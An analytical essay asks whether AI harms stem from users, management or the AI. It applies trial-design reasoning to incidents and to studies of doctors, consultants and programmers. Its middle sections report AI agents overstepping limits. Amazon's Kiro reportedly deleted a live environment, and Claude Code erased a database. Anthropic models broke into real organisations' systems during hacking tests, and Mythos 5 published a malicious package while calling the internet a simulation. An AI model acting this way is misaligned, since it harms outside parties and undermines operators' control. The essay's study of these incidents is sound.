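In medical research, an intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to each group. Here it gives 10 losses with the course and 20 without, so the course halves the losses. A per-protocol analysis includes only the people who complied. It gives a loss rate of 5%, compared with 20% for the untrained, so the course appears to prevent three quarters of the losses. *Why intention-to-treat matters* explains that the first analysis estimates the effect of prescribing a treatment, while the second tries to estimate its effect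 on people who stick to it.

Counting only people who comply can mislead, because they may have been more careful, or had easier work, from the start. The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s, is an example. About a third of the patients took less than 80% of their medication, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*. Among men who received a placebo, those who took it faithfully had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than those who did not. The placebo contained no active drug, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study that linked taking a placebo faithfully to better outcomes for car and workplace accidents.

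Researchers can sometimes correct for these differences. Murray and Hernán had earlier reduced the gap to 2.5 points by adjusting for the men's health and habits before and during the trial. In the main analysis of their 2018 paper, *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, the gap nearly disappeared, although the margin of error was more than 12 points either way. They had 39 pieces of information about each man at the start, and updated most of them every four months. A firm would need similarly good records of its programmers' experience, workload and tasks before it could attribute the difference between its careful and careless users to care.

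An employer deciding whether to pay for a course should usually count the results of everyone assigned to it, because the employer can't guarantee that people will follow it. Somebody who claims that proper use would prevent the harm is making a claim about people who do comply, and counting everyone assigned may underestimate the course's effect on them. But that person can't just count the compliant users and assume that the course caused their good record.

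### Four tests

A good test is one where the rival explanations predict different results. Rothman and Greenland give a medical example. Women who took oestrogen after the menopause were diagnosed with cancer of the womb lining more often. Some researchers suggested that oestrogen merely caused bleeding, which sent women to doctors who then found existing cancers. If so, the association should have been strongest among women who had recently started taking it, because the bleeding tends to begin early. It was no stronger among them than among long-term users, so this explanation could account for only a small fraction of the cases.

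Researchers can do something similar with AI by training the users, comparing organisations, changing the AI but keeping the same users, or replacing the AI with another tool. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it accounts for all the harm.

| Test | User explanation | Management explanation | AI-specific explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the users | Most of the harm disappears | Little changes while the organisation stays the same | Trained users still suffer extra harm |
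| Compare organisations | Harm depends on the skill of the staff, however the organisation is run | Well-run organisations avoid the harm | Well-run organisations with AI still suffer more harm than those without |
| Change the AI and keep the users | Little changes | Little changes | The harm rises or falls |
| Substitute another tool | The same people do similar harm | The same organisations suffer similar harm | The harm becomes rarer or milder |

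When causes interact, more than one of these predictions will be partly right, so the size of each effect matters more than whether it exists.

Training can give misleading results in both directions. A course may reduce incidents only because it frightens people into using the AI less, so researchers need to record how much people use it. A course may also seem to fail because trained people recognise and report problems they would previously have missed. And a very successful course may only have taught people to avoid a defect in the AI.

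Comparisons between organisations are harder to interpret, because well-run firms, like careful users, may have other advantages. They may also keep better records of their failures, which makes them look worse. Researchers should decide which firms are well run before they look at the incidents, or they will mistake luck for good management. They also need to include firms without AI. Comparing only the firms with AI in the worked example would show that good management cuts incidents from 15 to 5, but not that 3 of the remaining 5 would disappear without AI.

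When researchers change the AI, other things may change at the same time. A maker may release a new model together with new safety limits, and users may have gained experience since the old one. Users may also become less careful, or give the AI riskier jobs, if they hear that the new version is safer. Researchers can avoid much of this by assigning the versions at random over the same period and not telling users which one they have. If two models do equally badly, they may share a weakness, so that result wouldn't rule out the AI as a cause.

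To apply the substitution test, we ask whether the harm would still have occurred with another tool, a person or another AI model in the same place. The substitute has to be able to do the same job. If the job is rebuilding a mirror, for example, a program that can't delete files isn't a fair comparison, because the job requires deleting them. If the substitute is a person, we need to know how often people make the same mistake and how much damage they do before they notice. People often point out only that a human could have made the mistake, which shows little because humans can make almost any mistake.

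All of these tests need enough data, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose two well-run firms make 1,000 changes each, and the true rate is 5 serious incidents per 1,000 changes at the firm with AI and 2 at the firm without it. About one time in six, the firm with AI will have no more incidents than the other by chance. With 10,000 changes each, the expected numbers are 50 and 20, and this would very rarely happen. A small firm might therefore use AI for years without being able to tell from its own records whether it causes more incidents.

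To measure how AI and management interact, researchers need data on well-run and badly run firms, both with and without AI. They can't realistically assign firms to be badly run, but they can randomly assign particular rules. For example, they could give AI to some teams and not others, then require half the teams in each group to have a second person approve any deletion.

Investigators can recreate a single incident on a spare computer and run it many times. Suppose they give the same files and instructions to two AI models, 100 times each. If one model deletes the originals in 40 runs and the other never does, the user's instructions cannot explain the difference.

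## Would another tool have made the same mistake?

Amazon relied on a version of the substitution test when it blamed "user error" for the interruption that the *Financial Times* had linked to an AI tool. It said the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Whether that is right depends on what counts as the issue. An employee can have too much access with any tool, but the access did no damage until something used it.

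### A role with too much access

The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, what they are spending. According to GeekWire's summary, four people told the *Financial Times* that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change an AWS system in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings that the system ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

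Both sides accept that an AWS service failed in December and that AI tools were involved. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon calls their involvement a "coincidence". Amazon itself said that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". It denies that AI was the cause, and says the event was brief, limited to one region and so minor that no customers inquired about it. The *Financial Times* also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

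TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion, so the case for blaming Kiro rests on the newspaper's anonymous sources. For the sake of argument, this section assumes they are right.

The deletion could go through because of excessive permissions. With narrower permissions, the command would have failed whether it came from Kiro, a script or a person. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, told TechTarget that "AI or not", nobody should have that much access without peer review. This is good evidence for the prevention claim. But we also need Kiro's choice to explain why anything tried to delete the environment.

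An ordinary script would probably not have made that choice. It runs the commands somebody has written, so it would have deleted the environment only if its author had told it to or had made a mistake. Such mistakes can do far more damage than Kiro is supposed to have done. In October 2025 a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. But ordinary software doesn't usually come up with a new plan halfway through a repair.

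A person is a closer substitute for the AI. Engineers often rebuild cloud environments from scratch, so one of them might well have had the same idea. But most would probably have checked first whether customers were using the system.

Suppose engineers with this much access delete a live environment in 1 of every 1,000 repairs, and agents do so in 10 of every 1,000. Amazon would be right that a person could do the same thing, but having people do the repairs would have prevented nine of the agents' ten deletions.

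It would also help to know whether anybody approved the plan. Amazon said that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". If Kiro proposed the deletion and an engineer agreed to it, user error is a strong explanation. But The Decoder reports that a senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. If so, a person decided to let Kiro work alone, but Kiro selected the deletion itself.

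"User error" is an odd description even if AI is left out of it. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production (the live systems), which is a change to the organisation's rules. Its leaders had also set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and were tracking adoption closely. If managers promote an agent before limiting what it can access, bad management explains the mistake better than the engineer's error alone.

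The substitution test gives the reply more support in a case Nolan (2026) describes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation had wrong information about which systems were real and which were safe to delete. An ordinary clean-up script using the same information could easily have erased the site and database too. Grigorev, who recovered the data with help from AWS, admitted that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and execute the changes.

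### Advice from an old wiki

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week. One kept customers from checking out for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The *Financial Times* saw two versions of an internal document about a series of incidents going back months. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents.

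Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and blamed its systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have.

By Amazon's own account, though, the tool's bad advice was one of the causes. The others were the outdated page, the engineer's decision to follow the advice, and the systems that let the error spread.

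An ordinary search engine would have led the engineer to the old page itself, where a date or an unfamiliar name might have shown its age. An AI tool can turn the same page into an answer that looks current. But if the AI tool linked to the page and the engineer didn't look, the two tools differ little. A colleague who remembered the old page might have given the same advice. Updating the wiki would have helped in all these cases, which is a good argument for the management explanation.

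The deleted reference is weak evidence. It suggests that whoever drafted the document thought AI was a factor, but a colleague might have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the site's infrastructure, told staff something more informative. According to CNBC's account, which Roytburg cites, he acknowledged that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

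The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the temporary measures applied to about 335 systems. Engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them, according to NDTV. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. A general review rule makes sense whether the errors come from people or from AI, so we can't infer from it which of them Amazon was worried about.

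We also can't learn much from Amazon's count of one incident involving AI. If engineers used AI for half of all changes and this didn't affect the risk, we would expect AI to be involved in about two of four incidents, but by chance it would be involved in one or none nearly a third of the time.

### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic has published much more about its own incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. In each test, the model had to find secret information on a machine belonging to a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed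 the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests.

People had made other mistakes too. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look, and nobody was monitoring the tests closely enough to notice that it had reached the internet. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a second misconfiguration kept it from stopping. Before the session ended, it tried to give up seven more times and broke into an outside system.

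In July, Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its makers intend. By the end of August it blamed both, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two problems in the models' behaviour.

In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explained the change. Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. After further analysis, it concluded that they had tended to discount evidence that they were on the real internet, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could do harm. Anthropic still called the configuration error the proximate cause, and believed that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents. These conclusions are compatible,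 because the open connection let the models reach real systems and the models' tendencies determined what they did there.

The models did not all behave alike. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation while it published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. These differences could have come from the tests, since each model faced a different fictional scenario, and Anthropic warned in July that this was not a controlled comparison.

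### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic then ran a test closer to a true substitution. It took the records of three incidents, cut each one off just before a harmful step, and had nine models choose what to do next. The table shows approximately how often the original model and two newer ones did not take the harmful step.

| Incident replayed | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
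|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Every model that replayed the Mythos 5 incident had the same instructions, the same open connection and the same history. Mythos 5 went ahead about three quarters of the time and Opus 5 never did. The misconfiguration cannot explain that difference, so we need an AI-specific explanation. However, Opus 5 almost always went ahead in the research model's incident, where some older models usually did not, so we can't simply call it the safer model.

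Each replay covered only one step, and most models were continuing work that another model had begun, so they might never have got into that position themselves. The research model's decision to stop may also have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic replayed that moment.

Anthropic also tested the same model with different information. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. When Anthropic added a notice to that system that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. When a note from the operator prohibited access, the figure fell to zero. This is good evidence for the reply, since a clear instruction at the right moment would probably have prevented the attack. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to tell models "You should not access the internet" instead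 of telling them they have no access.

Clear instructions worked less reliably on Mythos 5. A reminder to use only the systems named in the task stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. An operator might reasonably expect a prohibition to last longer than that, and could hardly have repeated it before each of the more than 1,800 actions in the original run.

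Mythos 5 could also recognise the evidence it overlooked. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement about 1% of the time. Better evidence might not have stopped it. In replays of the moment before it committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system made it much more likely to say that the target might be real, but no less likely to act. It abandoned that route only when the evidence was unambiguous.

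Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized, from the lengths to which Mythos 5 had to go, that this was no longer just a test. That seems likely, but Anthropic did not test any people. A person could more easily have made Opus 4.7's initial mistake, because the real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one. An ordinary scanning program might also have reached the wrong system through an open connection, but it would not have devised the plan that Mythos 5 followed.

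This kind of behaviour has also occurred without the misconfiguration. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own hacking tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Giving the model that access was still a human decision, and the institute no longer does so as standard practice.

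Management decisions may also help explain why Mythos 5 behaved so badly. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle, and another version without them. Staff found the second version more usable, and tests at the time showed only a small decline in alignment, so Anthropic released that one. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. This was a management problem at the company that made the AI, and it changed the AI itself, so a customer could not have fixed it by managing their own staff better.

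Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge its models. But Anthropic later judged the models more harshly than it had at first, and it published the Mythos 5 record so that others could examine it. It also agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, extensive access for an investigation.

### What one incident leaves out

A replay can show whether another model would have acted differently at a particular moment, but not how often such moments arise. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found six that led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. We can't calculate from this how often models break into real systems when somebody leaves the connection open without knowing in how many of those runs the model actually obtained access.

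Incident reports also leave out the errors that AI prevents. Suppose engineers cause 12 outages in 10,000 repairs, and agents doing the same repairs cause 8. Three of the agents' outages are strange deletions that no engineer would have made, and the other five are of the usual kind. The three deletions need an AI-specific explanation, and news reports will probably concentrate on them. But the agents also avoided seven of the usual outages, so the firm had four fewer overall. Someone who studied only the deletions would correctly conclude that AI caused them, but could wrongly infer that the firm would be safer without it.

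To know whether AI makes more errors than people, researchers have to count both. Nolan reports that the code-review company CodeRabbit compared AI-written and human-written code in 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written code. CodeRabbit sells a product for finding such issues, and nobody randomly assigned the work to AI or people. Reviewers would also have caught many of the issues before they caused an outage.

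## Does training or experience remove the harm?

If the harm is a "skill issue", most of it should disappear once users have taken a good course or had enough practice. The most useful evidence comes from experiments with doctors, management consultants and programmers, although few of the experimenters compared trained people with untrained ones.

### Doctors with twenty hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan tried to diagnose six invented patients from written descriptions. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. A random half of the doctors received the model's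 advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

Assessors who did not know which advice a doctor had received then marked the doctors' reasoning. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

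These averages understate the effect of a wrong answer, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the whole 14-point gap came from the other three, where it would have been about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger still.

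All 44 doctors had taken the course, and using the AI was optional. The trial is good evidence that training doesn't remove the harm, but it doesn't show how much the training helped. To measure that, researchers would need to give flawed advice to untrained doctors as well. If flawed advice lowered untrained doctors' scores by 28 points on average and trained doctors' scores by 14, the course would have halved the harm.

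The trial also couldn't measure how often ChatGPT misleads doctors in practice, because the researchers chose the number of errors. Newer models should make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, which would make harm rarer but wouldn't help doctors spot the mistakes that remain.

The trial also doesn't show that the doctors would have been better off without AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that did include doctors without it. Among the 58 trained doctors who finished that trial, those who could consult a language model averaged 71.4%, while those with only conventional sources averaged 42.6%. The researchers take this as a sign of a critical need for AI education. But like the other trial, theirs had no untrained group, so the gain may come more from the model than from the course.

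In the same trial, the model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it. So trained doctors can also go wrong by ignoring good advice, and a course that only makes people more suspicious could do harm. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that doctors who were wrong adopted the model's right answer 64.3% of the time, and doctors who were right resisted the model's wrong answer 64.6% of the time.

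Suppose a doctor and a model disagree in 100 cases, and the model is right in 80 of them and the doctor in the other 20. At roughly those rates of accepting good advice and resisting bad advice, the doctor's final answer is right in 51 of the 80 cases and 13 of the 20, or 64 in all. Now suppose a course makes doctors so wary that they resist 85% of the bad advice but accept only half of the good advice. Their final answers are then right in 17 of the 20 cases but only 40 of the 80, or 57 in all. They follow bad advice in 3 cases instead of 7, but 7 more patients get a wrong diagnosis. A good course therefore has to help people tell good advice from bad.

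Checking the sources, the obvious way to do that, can backfire. In the false-reliance study, doctors judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer. When they thought at least one did, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But they also resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. Doctors who already believed an answer may have judged its sources more favorably, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. Even so, checking sources is the kind of rule an AI course would teach, and these doctors were misled more often when they thought the sources supported the answer.

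Changing what trained doctors see can help them further. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. A random half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Both groups had taken the training, so it can't explain the difference. However, neither group received error-free advice, so we don't know how much of the harm the cues removed.

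### Consultants and the jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, run in 2023 with the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and 758 of its consultants. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 alone, or with GPT-4 and a short prompting guide of videos and documents showing effective ways to use it. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time.

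About half of the consultants did 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, in which they invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch. The others advised the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had designed this problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The company's spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with its staff contained details that changed the answer. Anyone who simply gave GPT-4 the instructions, the data and the interviews would have got the wrong brand.

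| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer to the brand problem | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time on the brand problem | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average quality of the shoe tasks, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |

GPT-4 clearly made consultants worse at the brand problem, but there is weaker evidence that the guide made them even worse. The p-value for the difference between the two AI groups was between 0.082 and 0.095, depending on what else the researchers adjusted for. If the guide had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8 to 10 times in 100, and researchers conventionally want fewer than 5.

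With a gap of 10.6 points, a p-value of 0.082 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 23 points worse to about 1 point better, so the result does not mean that the guide probably had no effect. The guide may have done little damage, but it's unlikely to have helped much with this problem.

The guide did help on the shoe tasks, which GPT-4 was good at. The improvement over GPT-4 alone was small but statistically significant (p between 0.014 and 0.049). The consultants learned from the guide how to get more out of GPT-4, but this may have hurt their work on tasks GPT-4 did badly. Consultants with the guide also spent significantly less time on the brand problem than those with GPT-4 alone, perhaps because the guide led them to rely on GPT-4 more.

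The guide concentrated on using the tool effectively, so someone defending the reply could fairly argue that a course on its weaknesses might have worked better. But the doctors' course did cover critical evaluation, and flawed advice still lowered their scores by 14 points.

It is hard to argue that the consultants were careless or unqualified. BCG hires about 1% of applicants, and the brand problem resembled cases it uses in job interviews. The best performers earned a favourable mention to their supervisors, and the worst lost a form of recognition that counted towards their bonuses.

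Dell'Acqua and colleagues explain the results with what they call the jagged frontier. Tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on different sides of the boundary of what an AI can do. Success at a hard job is some evidence that a tool can manage an easier one, but this evidence is much less reliable for a language model than for most tools. A person can cross the boundary several times in one afternoon without noticing.

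This makes proper use hard to specify. "Use the AI only for tasks it does well" doesn't work as a rule because people can't tell beforehand whether they are following it. A consultant who gets a wrong answer learns too late, if at all, that the task was unsuitable. "Check everything carefully" is safer, but checking takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, and it may require the very ability the person wanted help with.

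An organisation can do some of this work for its staff by testing common tasks and telling people which ones to do without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested their tasks several times before the experiment to make sure each fell on the intended side of the frontier. Such testing is a sensible management remedy, though somebody would need to repeat it whenever the model changed.

Reviewing the finished work may be less effective, because the AI made wrong answers look better. BCG consultants and business students graded the recommendations for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence without knowing which brand was correct. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10; after statistical adjustment, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.8 points higher than this group, and those who also had the guide about 1.4 points higher. A manager who judged the work by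 the quality of its argument would therefore have been more likely to approve a mistake.

The percentages in this experiment are out of date, because the consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. A problem designed to be too hard for that model may not be too hard for a current one. But the abilities of newer models have still been uneven. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still struggled with some simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in an image. The weaknesses change as models improve, so experience with one model can leave a person with out-of-date ideas about the next.

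### Programmers and the learning curve

Software developers have had more practice with AI than most people, and METR's experiments with them are the best-known evidence on whether practice helps. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose tasks from open-source projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

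Losing time is a mild harm compared with losing a database. It is more worrying that the developers did not notice the loss, because people can't learn from experience to avoid a harm that feels like a benefit. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after about 15 jobs each they still thought it had saved them 20%.

Willison (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, suggested that the developers were still learning the tool. Most of the AI use was in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, which 56% of the developers had never used before. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, but the one with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster. Willison thought getting a real benefit from these tools takes much more learning than most people expect.

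This is a reasonable hypothesis, and METR's researchers accepted that it might be true. But one fast developer is very little evidence, since that person may have differed from the others in many ways. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, gave Willison several more reasons to doubt it. Some earlier studies found that AI sped up people who had no more experience with their tools than these developers had. More than 90% of the developers already had reasonable experience prompting language models, which was the only kind of experience most outside reviewers had worried about before the results came out. The usual view then was that Cursor was easy to pick up.

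The definition of a skilled user changed after the result came in. When researchers expected AI to help, experience with prompting seemed to be enough to count as skilled. After AI hadn't helped, critics also wanted many hours in Cursor. The new definition may be better. Its defenders could test this by choosing a number of hours in advance, recruiting developers who have spent that long in Cursor, and predicting that AI will speed up their work.

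Rush also pointed out that that test could mislead, because developers who use AI all the time may get worse at working without it. AI would then seem to help them more, even if they were no faster with it than before. Suppose a job takes a developer 10 hours with or without AI. A year later it still takes 10 hours with AI but 12 without it, because the developer is out of practice. A trial would now find that AI cuts the time by 17%.

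METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the early results and explains why the researchers did not trust them. The returning developers took 18% less time to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

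The returning developers' slowdown disappeared once they had more practice, as Willison would have predicted, but we can't tell how much the practice contributed because their tools improved at the same time. During 2025 many open-source developers took up agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can do far more of a job by themselves than an editor that suggests code. To separate the effects of skill and tools, researchers would have to give practised developers the old tools, or beginners the new ones. The interval is also wide enough that AI may still have made no difference to the developers' speed.

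Selection made the results even harder to interpret. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left some jobs out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said that doing too much "the old fashioned way" would make their head explode. Another finished none of the jobs METR had assigned to be done without AI.

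Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 40 hours to 28, a saving of 30%. If the developer keeps three of the four jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven take 28 hours without AI and 25 with it, so the measured saving is only 11%.

The developers who stayed away may also have been the ones who used AI best, in which case the trial lacked the strongest evidence for Willison's view. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, but it can't say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on jobs where developers had predicted AI would help substantially. The developers seem to have had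 some idea which jobs suited AI, so holding those jobs back would bias the result.

The 19% slowdown should therefore no longer be quoted as a general fact about AI and programming. METR itself thought developers were probably benefiting more by early 2026. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI at different times and found that both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity. With agents, however, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Some of the time a skilled user saves may therefore be offset by extra work for a colleague, which a trial that measures only the user's time would miss.

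METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided much of the selection problem because participants couldn't choose an easier job and didn't have to work without AI. They all had to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The study compares two models, so it doesn't measure the value of skill. But researchers could test training with the same design by giving everybody one model and randomly assigning half of them to a course.

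### Practice that doesn't teach

Experience can only remove the harm if people learn from it, and using AI may reduce what they learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

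The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. They were not significantly faster either. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors, typically three instead of one, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by fixing them. If so, someone who always works with AI may be slow to learn the skill needed to use it properly.

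Not everybody with AI did badly. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
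| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people who followed the last three patterns averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people who had no AI. This is some of the best evidence in favour of the reply. People using the same model got very different results, and the better ways of using it are easy to describe in advance, such as asking for an explanation of any code the AI writes. The people who did something like this took only a few minutes longer than those who handed over all the work.

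But the programmers chose their own way of working, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out. Someone curious about a new library will probably ask more questions and would probably have scored well anyway. Only two people followed the most successful pattern, so its 86% could easily be luck. A researcher would need to assign the patterns at random to find out whether they protect learning.

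People might not follow the rule even if it works. In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After more explicit warnings, about 25% still did. They solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and recording people's screens. An employer could also record screens, but few would want to do that all day to make sure their staff were learning.

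Other trials suggest that the result depends on what people ask the AI to do. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people access to an AI assistant. Access raised their scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they lost access.

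The same review describes trials with a total of 1,222 participants in which AI assistance improved people's immediate results but left them worse at working alone. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In both sets of results, people again chose how to use the AI. Still, the harm is not inevitable, since Contractor and Reyes found a benefit on average.

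More time with an AI doesn't necessarily improve people's habits. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants spent four weeks judging misinformation with the help of a chatbot. They were much more accurate with its help, but their unaided accuracy, measured right after they talked to the chatbot, declined over the four weeks. The researchers suspect that dependence on the chatbot or tiredness was partly responsible.

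Better models make METR's slowdown finding obsolete, but not these findings. The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment could already solve both tasks, so its mistakes were not the main problem. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to leave users even less to do, and so less to learn. A maker can try to design the product to encourage better habits, as in an experiment that gave school pupils one of two versions of an AI tutor.

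### Courses that changed what people did

A few recent trials come closer to testing training itself because they compare people who took a course with people who did not. The results are encouraging but modest.

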